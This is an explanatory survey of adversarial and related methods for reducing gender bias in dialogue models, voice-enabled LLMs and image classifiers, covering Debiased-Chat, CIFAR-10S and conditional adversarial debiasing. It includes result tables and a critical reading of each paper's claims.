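A dialogue system can't simply ignore gender. A reply about a woman who acts may reasonably contain "she" and "actress", and "he gave birth to a baby" would be an odd reply. But the same system may insult a woman where it would have praised a man. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2020) proposed a training method called Debiased-Chat, which is meant to keep the gendered words and remove the insults and stereotypes. As in a DANN, an adversary learns to predict gender while the main network learns to make it fail. But this adversary receives only part of the information in a reply, and an entropy loss replaces the gradient reversal layer.

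In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on Twitter conversations generated the reply "I'm sure he's going to be a great guest" to a message about a man. When they changed "he" to "she" in the message, the reply became "I'm sure she's a little jealous". This bias concerns the person the message is about. Bias can also depend on who is speaking or listening, but they did not study those cases.

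### Biased and unbiased gender features

The measures of bias come from earlier work by much the same group. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) collected Twitter messages containing gender words and made a copy of each with those words swapped, such as "she" for "he" or "wife" for "husband". They gave both versions to a dialogue model and used a classifier to label each reply as offensive or not. They also used a sentiment tool to score each reply from −1 to 1, counting scores above 0.8 as positive and scores below −0.8 as negative. Finally, they counted the career words in the replies, such as "engineer" and "office", and the family words, such as "wedding" and "parent". They defined a model as fair on a measure if the average was the same for both versions of the messages.

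Debiased-Chat bases its definition of bias on this list. *Biased gender features* are offensive or strongly emotional expressions, and career or family words, that are associated with one gender. *Unbiased gender features* are gendered terms and other words or phrases that people use specifically for one gender. For example, "actress" is an unbiased feature in "she is an actress and famous for her natural beauty", while "jealous" is a biased feature in the reply about the jealous woman.

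Liu and colleagues collected examples without bias because nobody can list every biased phrase. From each set of dialogues, they took the utterances that contained male words but no female words, or the reverse. They then discarded any that were offensive or strongly emotional, or that contained a career or family word. This left 288,255 utterances from Twitter and 57,598 from Reddit's film discussions.

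### Splitting an utterance into two vectors

An autoencoder learns from this filtered corpus to separate gender from content. Its encoder reads an utterance word by word and produces one vector, which two small layers turn into 200 gender features and 800 *semantic features*. The decoder has to reconstruct the utterance from both sets together. Reconstruction alone doesn't determine which information goes where, so four classifiers help to sort it:

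| Classifier reads | Classifier predicts | The autoencoder learns to |
|---|---|---|
| Gender features | Gender | Help it |
| Semantic features | Gender | Make it fail |
| Gender features | The other words in the utterance | Make it fail |
| Semantic features | The other words in the utterance | Help it |

"The other words" leaves out gender words and very common words such as "the". The two word classifiers are necessary because the autoencoder could otherwise put the whole utterance into the gender features and leave the semantic features empty. That would meet the training objectives for both gender classifiers and still allow a perfect reconstruction.

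Each training step first updates the two adversaries (the classifiers that should fail) on their ordinary prediction losses. It then updates the autoencoder and the two helpful classifiers together on

L = L_rec + 10·L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + 3·L₄

L_rec is the reconstruction loss, and L₁ to L₄ belong to the four classifiers in the order of the table. L₁ is the usual −log p for the correct gender. The purpose of L₂ is to make the adversary's two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, equal. Its printed formula is their entropy:

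L₂ = −(p₀ log p₀ + p₁ log p₁)

L₂ has the wrong sign as printed. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the two probabilities are equal, and falls to 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Minimising it would therefore push the probabilities apart, not bring them close to even as Liu and colleagues state, and would reward semantic features from which the adversary can predict gender confidently. Training has to maximise the entropy, so L₂ needs a minus sign in front, as does L₃. The mistake is probably only in the paper, not the code, because training with the printed sign would hardly have removed as much gender information from the semantic features as it did.

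With the sign corrected, this is the entropy objective that Roy and Boddeti had used for images. Like gradient reversal, it provides little gradient for training the features when the adversary is nearly perfect. If the adversary gives the true gender a probability of 0.99, the objective's slope with respect to the adversary's score is only about 0.05.

### Gradients through sampled words

The dialogue model consists of two LSTMs, one that encodes the message and one that generates the reply. It is first trained on all the dialogues to predict the replies people gave. In the adversarial stage that follows, the model generates a reply, the trained autoencoder splits it into gender features and semantic features, and two new classifiers predict from these features whether the message was about a man or a woman.

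The dialogue model is trained so that the classifier can predict gender from the gender features, which encourages words like "he" and "actress", while the adversary cannot predict it from the semantic features. If "jealous" appears mostly in replies to messages about women, the adversary can learn to use the word to predict gender, and training then pushes the dialogue model away from that pattern.

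The difficulty is that the dialogue model chooses its words by sampling. It gives each of 30,000 words a probability and draws one. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the drawn word as it was, so the slope is zero, and occasionally replaces it with an entirely different word. Either way there is no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues solve this with the *Gumbel-Softmax* trick, which starts from the fact that one can sample a word by adding a suitable random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picking the word with the highest total. The trick replaces the pick with a set of weights:

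weight of word i = e^(tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ/τ)

Here tᵢ is the total for word i, and τ is called the temperature. Suppose there are only two words, "jealous" with a total of 0.2 and "tired" with −0.4. At τ = 1 their weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and at τ = 0.3 they are 0.88 and 0.12. The autoencoder receives a blend of the two words in these proportions. The blend changes smoothly with the dialogue model's parameters, so gradients can pass through it. A low temperature makes the blend more like a real word. In Debiased-Chat, τ starts at 1 and is divided by 1.1 every 200 iterations until it is below 0.3, which takes 2,600 iterations.

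Each round of training has three parts:

- two updates of the adversary, on replies sampled from the dialogue model
- two updates of the dialogue model and the helpful classifier, on the sum of the ordinary loss and the two gender losses
- one ordinary update of the dialogue model on messages without gender words, which steadies the training and preserves the model's ability to talk about other things

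Training stops when the model passes a fairness test on a validation set.

One weakness of this design is that it trains on real messages, and those about men differ from those about women in topic as well as in gender words. If more of the messages about men concern football, a reply about football is evidence of gender, so the adversary penalises it even though it is a good reply. The correlation between gender and income causes the same problem on the census data.

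### Replies to 30,000 pairs of messages

For the final test, Liu and colleagues built 30,000 pairs of messages from each dataset that differed only in their gender words. The comparison included two methods without an adversary. *Word swapping*, also called counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each gendered dialogue to the training data with all the gender words swapped. *Embedding regularisation* penalises the distance between the word vectors of counterparts such as "he" and "she". In each cell below, the first number is for messages about men and the second is for messages about women.

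| | Original | Word swapping | Embedding regularisation | Debiased-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, offensive replies (%) | 17.5 / 22.3 | 30.8 / 32.1 | 24.1 / 24.1 | 12.8 / 13.3 |
| Twitter, positive replies (%) | 12.2 / 4.6 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 3.3 / 2.9 |
| Twitter, negative replies (%) | 0.37 / 1.87 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Twitter, career words per 100 replies | 1.36 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
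| Twitter, family words per 100 replies | 3.2 / 15.0 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Reddit, offensive replies (%) | 21.3 / 27.3 | 38.3 / 52.9 | 48.1 / 48.1 | 17.4 / 17.8 |

Debiased-Chat reduced the gender gap in offensive replies on Twitter from 4.8 points to 0.5, and it was the only method that made offensive replies rarer for both genders. Word swapping narrowed the gap on Twitter but made offensive replies more common for both genders, and on Reddit it widened the gap from 6.0 points to 14.6.

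Embedding regularisation removed the gaps almost completely. This makes the model almost perfectly fair by the definition in *Does Gender Matter?*, but only because a network with nearly the same vector for "he" and "she" can hardly distinguish the male and female versions of a message. It replied "I don't think she is. I just don't think she is." to both a message about a sick boy and the same message about a girl. Nearly half of its replies on Reddit were offensive. In the two examples that Liu and colleagues print, word swapping also gave both genders the same dull replies, such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that".

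Two kinds of score measure the quality of the replies. BLEU measures how many of the words (BLEU-1), word pairs (BLEU-2) or three-word phrases (BLEU-3) in a generated reply also occur in the reply a person gave. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of generated words, so a model that repeats itself scores low. All the values are percentages.

| | Original | Word swapping | Embedding regularisation | Debiased-Chat |
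|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BLEU-1 | 7.40 | 7.15 | 6.90 | 7.65 |
| Twitter, BLEU-2 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 2.17 | 2.01 |
| Twitter, BLEU-3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Twitter, Distinct-2 | 2.90 | 1.28 | 1.91 | 3.46 |
| Reddit, BLEU-1 | 11.92 | 11.39 | 12.04 | 12.79 |
| Reddit, BLEU-3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Reddit, Distinct-2 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Debiased-Chat produced the most varied replies on both datasets. Embedding regularisation produced more varied replies than the original model on Reddit, so it doesn't always reduce variety. Debiased-Chat's BLEU scores were the best on Reddit but mixed on Twitter, where the scores for longer phrases fell slightly. BLEU is a crude measure of conversation, because most messages have many good replies and the score rewards similarity to just one.

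### Gender that remains, and praise that disappears

Debiasing greatly narrowed the gap in positive replies on Twitter, which had been 7.5 points, but it did so by making positive replies rarer for both genders. They fell from 12.2% to 3.3% in replies about men and from 4.6% to 2.9% in replies about women. The remaining gap is statistically significant (p = 0.008), so the model is still unfair on that measure by its developers' own criterion. Career and family words also almost disappeared from the Twitter replies. On Reddit, positive replies became more common for both genders but remained below 1%.

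The other gaps "passed" the test, meaning only that p was above 0.05. For offensive replies on Twitter, the difference between 12.8% and 13.3% gives p = 0.083 with 30,000 pairs. With 300,000 pairs, the number in *Does Gender Matter?*, the same difference would be about 5.5 standard errors and would clearly fail the test. The messages come in matched pairs, but the test treats the two sets of replies as independent, which makes it less sensitive if the two replies in a pair tend to be alike.

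A more serious uncertainty is how much retraining the models would change the results, since Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The 2019 study used nearly the same network, trained on about as many Twitter dialogues, without debiasing. In that study, 36.8% of the replies about men and 40.1% of those about women were offensive, and only 2.6% and 2.5% were positive. These figures differ from those of Debiased-Chat's baseline at least as much as Debiased-Chat's do, though some of the difference may come from the test messages, which were from a different collection.

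Liu and colleagues also tested the autoencoder with linear probes on utterances held back from the filtered corpus. A probe could identify gender from the gender features with 97.1% accuracy on Twitter and 99.96% on Reddit. From the semantic features, which should not reveal gender, its accuracy was 68.0% on Twitter and 60.0% on Reddit. They call this just slightly better than guessing and conclude that the separation is perfect. That conclusion is too generous, because if half the utterances are about men, 68% is 18 points above guessing, which is more than the leakage of race that Elazar and Goldberg found in their adversarially trained tweet classifiers. A nonlinear probe might find more gender information in the semantic features.

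Some of this leakage may be harmless, since topics differ between genders even in unbiased utterances. But if traces of words like "actress" remain in the semantic features, the adversary will discourage words that Debiased-Chat is supposed to keep. The autoencoder was also trained without insults, because the filter removed them all, yet the method relies on it to put insults into the semantic features. The fall in offensive replies suggests that it often does, but nobody tested this directly.

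The definition of an unbiased feature also causes problems. In one example, Debiased-Chat received a message about a sick boy and the same message about a girl. It answered the first with "He is a very handsome man" and the second with "I love her and she is a beautiful woman", repeating the last part. Neither reply addresses the child's illness. Liu and colleagues present the replies as a success because the autoencoder identifies "handsome", "man", "beautiful" and "woman" as unbiased gender features. Many people would call a habit of commenting on looks a gender stereotype, but the method counts as unbiased whatever an offence classifier, a sentiment threshold and two word lists do not catch. Liu and colleagues rightly point out that others can change the filter and retrain, but somebody then has to think of each stereotype in advance, which adversarial training was supposed to make unnecessary.

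### Measuring and reducing gender bias in chat assistants

Debiased-Chat's networks were tiny by current standards and answered one message at a time. Researchers now often test how chat assistants treat their users as well as how they talk about other people. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) replayed real prompts to six OpenAI models while changing the user's name. One prompt asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects to Anthony 95% of the time and to Ashley about half the time.

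A second language model then checked pairs of responses for harmful stereotypes. The score for a prompt is the probability that a random pair fits a stereotype minus the probability that it fits the reverse. If every mixed pair of education and engineering projects counts, the "ece" prompt fits the stereotype with a probability of about 0.5 × 0.95 and the reverse with about 0.5 × 0.05, so its score is about 0.45. The subtraction is needed because responses vary by chance. If both names got each kind of project half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype even though the name had no effect. The second model must also not be shown which response went to which name. When it was shown this, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. With the names hidden, its labels closely matched human ratings on gender, but matched them less well on some kinds of racial bias.

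The bias is much smaller over ordinary prompts than in that example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the highest rate for gender was about 2%, for stories written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models generally scored lower. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in the quality of the responses. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges limits to the study, including its focus on English, two genders and common American names. OpenAI still used a version of the test in its 2026 report on GPT-5.6, with over 600 prompts chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in an older model. Anthropic has used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, whose questions mention social groups explicitly.

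Academic tests also usually rely on names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hiring experiments with typically male and female names, and others with neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six locally run models fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between first names. Over 300,000 responses, gender had a larger effect than age, popularity or race, and the models more often chose names that were less stereotypically male. Word pairs and name lists mostly leave out people who are neither men nor women. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants described some language model responses as condescending and stereotypical.

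The main remedy in chat assistants is further training on judgements of whole responses. Eloundou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning after pre-training greatly reduced the biases they measured. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses. GPT-4 wrote the biased version of each sentence, a person edited the better one, and training made the edited version more probable relative to the biased one. Neither method needs the Gumbel-Softmax trick, because neither has to send a gradient through a sampled word. Reinforcement learning uses a score for the finished response, and direct preference optimisation compares the probabilities of two existing responses. Preference training can also use a person's judgement that "beautiful woman" is the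 wrong thing to write about a sick girl.

Some recent papers use older or more local methods, without an adversary. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) applied word swapping to Maltese language models, changing 17.4% of the sentences. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) identifies the neurons in a model's last layer that contribute most to confident guesses about a demographic group, and alters their activity. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) does use gradient reversal, but for a task much closer to income prediction than to conversation. It removes gender from features computed from biographies before a small network predicts a hiring score.

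### Gradient reversal in voice models

Adversaries have a new use in chat assistants that take voice input. A model that processes speech directly, without a transcript, can detect from the voice whether the speaker is likely to be a man or a woman. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played eight such models recordings of men and women saying the same things, and asked which of two words, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker. They measured bias with a log odds ratio, which is 0 if the choice doesn't depend on the speaker's gender. If a model picks the stereotypically male word for 55% of men and the stereotypically female word for 55% of women, the log odds ratio is log((55 × 55)/(45 × 45)), or 0.40.

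Gemini Pro 2.5 was the most biased, with a ratio of 0.63 for occupations. When it read the same content as text after a typically male or female name, its ratio was 0.23. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, and the models that were poor at recognising a speaker's gender generally had ratios near zero. This suggests that removing a model's ability to recognise gender might reduce the bias, and a DANN could be used to do this.

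Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, tried it on three voice models. They froze everything except the audio encoder, the part that turns sound into features, averaged its output into one vector, and attached a gender classifier through a gradient reversal layer. An ordinary language loss kept the encoder useful. Training took only 4,000 recordings. They then asked each model for the speaker's gender, with a third option for "unclear":

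| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender, before → after | 81.5% → 46.0% | 99.9% → 54.5% | 96.4% → 50.8% |
| Declined to answer, after | 28.8% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Correct when it did answer, after | 64.5% | 54.5% | 80.8% |
| Audio understanding, before → after | 42.1% → 46.6% | 75.0% → 71.3% | 75.3% → 73.5% |
| Log odds ratio, before → after | 0.40 → 0.10 | 0.24 → 0.10 | 0.25 → 0.18 |

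The first row counts refusals as errors, so the near-chance scores of all three models don't by themselves show success. Nemotron answered 62.9% of the time and was right in 80.8% of those cases, which gives an overall accuracy of 50.8%. It could still identify gender quite well, and it used the correct pronoun in 72% of cases when asked to describe a voice.

Qwen3-Omni never declined to answer, and labelled 95.5% of the voices female. The percentages imply that its answers still depended on the speaker's gender, although Al Ali and colleagues describe it as predicting "female" most of the time regardless of gender. On recordings with equal numbers of men and women, a model that always answered "female" would be right 50% of the time. Qwen3-Omni answered "male" for 4.5% of the voices and was right 54.5% of the time overall, which is possible only if practically every voice it called male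 belonged to a man. The encoder had therefore kept gender information, but the model had become strongly biased against answering "male".

One possible reason is that the adversary received only the average of the encoder's output, while the language model receives the whole sequence and can use cues lost in the average. Al Ali and colleagues did not measure the leakage directly by training a new probe on the finished features. Stereotyped choices still became less frequent in all three models, most clearly in Qwen2-Audio. As with Han and colleagues' tweets, incomplete removal was enough to reduce bias in the output.

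The modified models were more likely to get a speaker's gender wrong or to avoid pronouns, so Al Ali and colleagues also tried to build a model that recognizes gender but doesn't use it unless asked. This is close to Debiased-Chat's original aim. They trained a fresh copy of each model to imitate the original on general audio tasks and the modified version on 34 prompts that invite stereotypes, such as asking what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten. The copies could still recognize gender, but the log odds ratios of the best versions were 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21, so Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron had barely improved on the originals. More than 80% of the versions saved during training for those two models were more biased than the originals. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to the general training data, which favored short, confident answers and included one that attributed a speaker's nurturing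 and gentle tone to her "female gender".

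## Gender in image recognition

The list of objects that a network recognizes in a photograph can reveal a person's gender without stating it, because some objects appear more often with women and others with men. In the COCO dataset, for example, photographs with plates contain significantly more women than men. Wang and colleagues measured how much more accurately gender can be predicted from a network's output than from correct labels with random errors added to match the network's accuracy. They then used an adversary to reduce the difference.

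### Leakage and bias amplification

*Dataset leakage* is how often an attacker correctly predicts gender from an image's true labels, without seeing the image. *Model leakage* is the same measure with the network's predictions in place of the true labels. On COCO, dataset leakage was 67.7% and model leakage was 70.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The gap between these two numbers is small, but the network's predictions contain many mistakes, and random mistakes would make gender harder to guess. Wang and colleagues therefore changed true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the predictions, and measured dataset leakage again. Their measure of accuracy is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted labels that are right and R is the share of true labels that the network finds. At the network's F1 of 53.75%, dataset leakage was only 60.53%. *Bias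 amplification* is the difference at equal accuracy:

Δ = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same F1 = 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93

On imSitu, the collection of activities, Δ was 20.47, even though imSitu has a more even mix of men and women. (*DPA* (2024) offers a later measure that separates the effect of gender on predicted activities from the effect of activities on predicted gender.)

The comparison is slightly unfair to the network. One attacker receives a yes or no for each true label, while the other receives the network's raw scores, which contain more detail. A low score for "handbag" means no, but how low it is may reveal something about gender. Some of the measured amplification may come from this difference in inputs. The difference matters less when comparing two networks, since the attacker receives raw scores from both.

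### Why balanced labels were not enough

An obvious remedy is to balance the data. Wang and colleagues discarded images until every label occurred about equally often with men and with women:

| | COCO, all | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images of men / women | 16,225 / 6,601 | 3,078 / 3,078 | 14,199 / 10,102 | 7,342 / 7,342 |
| Dataset leakage (%) | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
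| Dataset leakage at the network's F1 (%) | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Model leakage (%) | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

The true labels now revealed almost nothing about gender, yet amplification was slightly higher than before, probably because the photographs still contained unlabelled cues, such as the children in the cooking example. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

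Combinations of labels can also remain unbalanced even when each label is balanced on its own. In an example from *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a dog, a pizza and a couch appear together mostly with men. Such combinations explain little of the result here, because the attacker receives all the labels at once and could have used them.

Unlabelled cues are hard to avoid. According to *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), a classifier given only the average colour of a COCO image can predict gender with an AUROC of 0.58. A classifier given the image with a rectangle covering the whole person reaches 0.71.

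### An adversary on pixels or on features

Wang and colleagues tried attaching an adversary at three places in a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers:

- The image itself. A second network produces a mask that dims parts of the photograph, and the adversary predicts gender from the masked image. An extra loss keeps the masked image close to the original.
- The fourth block of convolutional layers, partway through the feature extractor.
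- The fifth and last block, just before the label predictor.

The researchers first trained the adversary alone, so that its gradients would be useful from the start, and gave it equal numbers of men and women in every batch. For comparison, they also blurred or blacked out the people in the images before ordinary training. Leakage and F1 are percentages, and amplification is in points.

| | COCO: leakage | Amplification | F1 | imSitu: leakage | Amplification | F1 |
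|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5 | 9.3 | 51.8 | 75.7 | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| People blurred | 68.2 | 8.2 | 50.3 | | | |
| People blacked out along their outlines | 65.7 | 6.0 | 48.7 | | | |
| Boxes around people blacked out | 64.0 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 63.1 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversary on the image | 68.5 | 8.0 | 52.8 | 71.3 | 15.5 | 36.9 |
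| Adversary on block 4 | 66.7 | 6.5 | 51.1 | 72.4 | 16.2 | 38.4 |
| Adversary on block 5 | 64.9 | 4.6 | 52.5 | 62.7 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Adversary on block 5, balanced data | 54.9 | 2.5 | 39.0 | 57.5 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

The adversary on the last block did best, reducing amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu while lowering F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out people's outlines lowered F1 by about 5 points on COCO and removed less of the amplification. Blacking out whole boxes also hides objects that people are holding, which probably explains the large drop in F1. Combining the adversary with balanced data gave the lowest amplification but lowered F1 further, mostly because balancing the data meant discarding so many images.

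The masks from the image adversary sometimes hide the whole person and sometimes only the face or clothing, while leaving objects such as a frisbee or a bench visible.

*Men Also Like Shopping* adjusts predictions so that their gender ratios match the training data, but this method did not reduce amplification by this measure. In a network that predicts gender as well as objects, amplification went from 12.9 to 13.2 points with the method and fell to 4.8 with an adversary.

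These results are good but have two limits. Wang and colleagues trained new attackers on the finished networks' predictions but not on the features, which may reveal far more, as they did in Han and colleagues' sentiment classifiers. Wang and colleagues also checked that no single object or activity suffered disproportionately, but they did not report error rates for men and women separately, so the results don't show whether the network became better at recognising men who cook.

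### CIFAR-10S

With photographs of people, nobody knows how accurate a network would have been without the bias. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, designed a test in which this is known. They made CIFAR-10S (S for skewed) by turning some of the images grey in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In the training data, 95% of the images are in colour for five of the classes, and 95% are grey for the other five. The test set contains every image once in colour and once in grey.

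The skewed use of colour in the training data made an ordinary network worse at recognising objects in colour images. After training on CIFAR-10S, it classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on grey images classified 93.0% of them correctly.

The table compares several remedies. The bias score is 0 if each class receives equally many predictions from colour and grey images.

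| Method | Accuracy, colour (%) | Accuracy, grey (%) | Mean (%) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 0.074 |
| Repeating the rare images | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 0.066 |
| Adversary, confusion loss | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 0.101 |
| Adversary, gradient reversal with projection | 84.6 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 0.094 |
| One classifier for 20 class-and-colour pairs, corrected for their frequencies | 91.2 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 0.040 |
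| Separate classifiers, using the one for the image's domain | 89.2 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 0.069 |
| Separate classifiers, scores added | 92.4 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 0.004 |

Both adversaries made the network less accurate and more biased, which is worse than the usual trade-off of lower accuracy for less bias. This happened on a balanced test set, where relying on colour does not help.

The adversaries did badly because colour and class are strongly correlated. Even if the features identified the class perfectly and contained nothing else, an adversary could predict colour with 95% accuracy by naming the usual colour for that class. To defeat it, the feature extractor has to make the mostly coloured classes look like the mostly grey ones, and plots of the features show the classes overlapping in this way. The base-rate bound, extended to ten classes, implies that a classifier using perfectly invariant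 features would misclassify at least 45% of the training images.

The adversarially trained networks were far from invariant to colour. A linear probe could identify colour from their features with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 99.0% from the ordinary features. Adversarial training had therefore removed information about the class while leaving a good deal about colour.

Wang, Qinami and colleagues add another explanation. They trained a network only on colour images, so it had no skew to learn from, and found that a linear classifier could use its features to distinguish colour from grey images with 82% accuracy. Features useful for recognising objects evidently respond to colour even without that skew, and suppressing that response may harm recognition.

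The result does not depend on colour. When the second domain contained similar ImageNet images instead of grey ones, ordinary training scored 79.4% and the two adversarial methods scored 74.1% and 73.1%.

### Separate classifiers for each domain

The best method in the table does the opposite of an adversary by letting the network use the attribute during training and then averaging over it. One feature extractor feeds two label predictors, one trained only on colour images and the other only on grey ones. For a new image, the network adds the two predictors' scores for each class and chooses the class with the highest total.

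An idealised example shows why this works. Suppose that trucks are 19 times as common as cats among the colour images in the training data, and cats are 19 times as common as trucks among the grey ones. The colour predictor then gives "truck" a head start of log 19, or 2.94, and the grey predictor gives "cat" the same head start. If a colour image looks slightly more like a cat, adding 1 point to "cat" in both predictors, the colour predictor scores "truck" higher by 1.94 and the grey predictor scores "cat" higher by 3.94. Adding their scores cancels the head starts and leaves "cat" ahead by 2. The colour predictor alone would have given the wrong answer, which helps to explain why that version scored only 88.9%.

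The method needs a domain label for every training image, as adversarial training does, but not for new images. It doesn't hide gender information, so it is unsuitable when the features must not reveal gender.

Each predictor also trains on only part of the data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) repeated the test with a much smaller training set. Accuracy on colour images fell to 59.25%, and the bias score rose by 575%.

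The advantage was smaller on real faces. Wang, Qinami and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to predict 39 attributes such as "smiling" or "bald". On average, 80% of the people with a given attribute had the same gender. The team measured mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over all thresholds, and weighted it so that men and women counted equally. Ordinary training scored 74.7%, an adversary 71.9% and separate classifiers 76.3%. Repeating the rare images did best, at 77.6%. The team considered only versions of the adversary that made gender at least one point harder to predict, which excluded any that matched ordinary training by having no effect.

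Hirota and colleagues found a different ranking on COCO. Their leakage score measures how much more confidently and correctly an attacker predicts gender from predictions than from true labels. Each cell gives mAP, then leakage:

| | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 / 13.4 | 72.8 / 14.3 | 76.3 / 18.2 |
| Adversary | 63.3 / 3.3 | 67.8 / 4.4 | 69.6 / 4.7 |
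| Separate classifiers | 60.4 / 10.4 | 67.9 / 11.4 | 72.6 / 15.0 |
| Synthetic people | 66.0 / 7.5 | 71.9 / 8.4 | 75.5 / 8.2 |

The adversary reduced leakage by far the most, as expected, since only the adversary trains the network to hide gender. Separate classifiers reduced it only a little. But the adversary also lowered mAP, and it did so more for better networks, from 3.1 points for the weakest to 6.7 for the strongest.

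The last row is Hirota and colleagues' own method, which replaces the people in each photograph with generated men and women. Each scene, including its unlabelled details, then appears with both genders. This kept most of the accuracy and about halved the leakage. However, all the people had to be synthetic. When the team mixed real photographs with generated ones, the networks learned a new shortcut, treating traces of image generation as a sign of a woman.

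### Independence given the label

The failure on CIFAR-10S suggests that the adversary enforced the wrong condition. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* that the features should be independent of the unwanted attribute *given the label*, not independent of it overall.

They consider a case where a signal S, such as the shape of an animal, determines the label L. The attribute B, such as the colour of its fur, has no real connection with the label, but the way people collected the training data created one. In the simplest version, everything is linear:

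L = ζS and B = αS + noise

A perfect classifier outputs the label itself, F = ζS. Its covariance with the attribute B is ζα · Var(S), which is zero only if the data are unbiased (α = 0), the signal never varies or the label doesn't depend on the signal. An adversary that enforces overall independence therefore penalises the perfect classifier, and this penalty can be reduced by weakening the link between the output and the signal. The perfect classifier does satisfy the conditional criterion, because F is fixed once the label is known and so gives no further information about B.

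Wang and colleagues measure bias amplification by subtracting dataset leakage from model leakage, because even correct labels reveal something about gender. Their adversary, however, penalises all the gender information it can recover from the features, including what correct labels would reveal.

Reimers and colleagues varied the share of dogs with dark fur in training images of cats and dogs, gave the same share of cats light fur, and tested on balanced data. Both debiased versions below use a statistical measure of dependence as the penalty instead of a second classifier, and they differ only in whether that measure takes the label into account. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

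| Dogs with dark fur | Ordinary training | Overall independence | Independence given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 40% | 85.9 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 60% | 86.6 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| 80% | 82.9 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The conditional version did better than the overall version whenever the data were biased, and the gap tended to grow with the bias. The conditional version never beat ordinary training by more than 1.8 points, so it mainly avoided the harm that the overall version caused.

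One result fits the theory less well and suggests that choosing the right criterion is not enough if the training doesn't work well. On artificial images of crosses and squares, Reimers and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' adversary for equalised odds, which is also meant to produce independence given the label. It scored 74.7% and 75.0% in two experiments where ordinary training scored 81.9% and 79.1%. Reimers and colleagues tuned their own method but used published settings for rival methods, which may account for part of the difference.

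The proof also does not cover many questions of fairness. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where a system should ignore pregnancy. Sex does affect absence, so the correlation will still exist when the system is in use. The same is true of a classifier of cooking photographs if women appear more often in the cooking photographs it is used on.

### Face recognition tests from 2025 and 2026

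Recent comparisons on face images usually include an adversary as a baseline, and its results depend heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned it. In *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025), an adversary on CelebA reduced the parity gap from 0.160 to 0.130 and the equalised odds gap from 0.080 to 0.070, while accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.8%. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning of a model that predicts black hair improved the fairness score for demographic parity from 0.658 to 0.727 but lowered the fairness score for true positive rates from 0.988 to 0.963.

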